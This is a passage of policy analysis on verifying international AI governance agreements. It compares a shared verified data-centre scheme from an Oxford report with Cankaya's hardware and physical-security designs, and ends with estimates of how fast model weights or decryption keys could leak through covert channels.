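In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic about technology that both sides verify together. They judge that states could not reliably verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would put purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and create a separate data centre that both sides had verified and could use for confidential checks.

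Cankaya wants a system that states could install in weeks or months, largely from parts already on sale, and in which confidential data never leave the owner's building. Nobody has yet built the whole system, but for a first agreement it is probably more realistic than a shared data centre, which would also be a very attractive target because it would hold secrets from both sides.

Harack and colleagues class agreements to share AI resources with another state as already verifiable, but only if the sending state can tolerate the risk of misuse. No hardware would remove that risk, because even perfect custody would show only that the weights had arrived safely, and the recipient could still use them against the sender.

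Both of Cankaya's designs depend on physical security, because a tap cannot record a drive that somebody carries out the door. The working paper calls for continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cabling, and everyone who enters and what they touch, along with random inspections of the equipment. It treats tamper-evident seals as a useful extra, never as the only protection. Inspectors could steal secrets themselves, so Cankaya suggests teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

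Guards and sensors don't have to stop every hidden signal to protect the weights. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep secret transmissions, for example by radio or through the power lines, below a few thousand bits a second. At 1,000 bits a second, a 2 TB model would take about 500 years to leak. But a 256-bit decryption key would leak in a quarter of a second, and a thief who already had the encrypted weights would need only the key.
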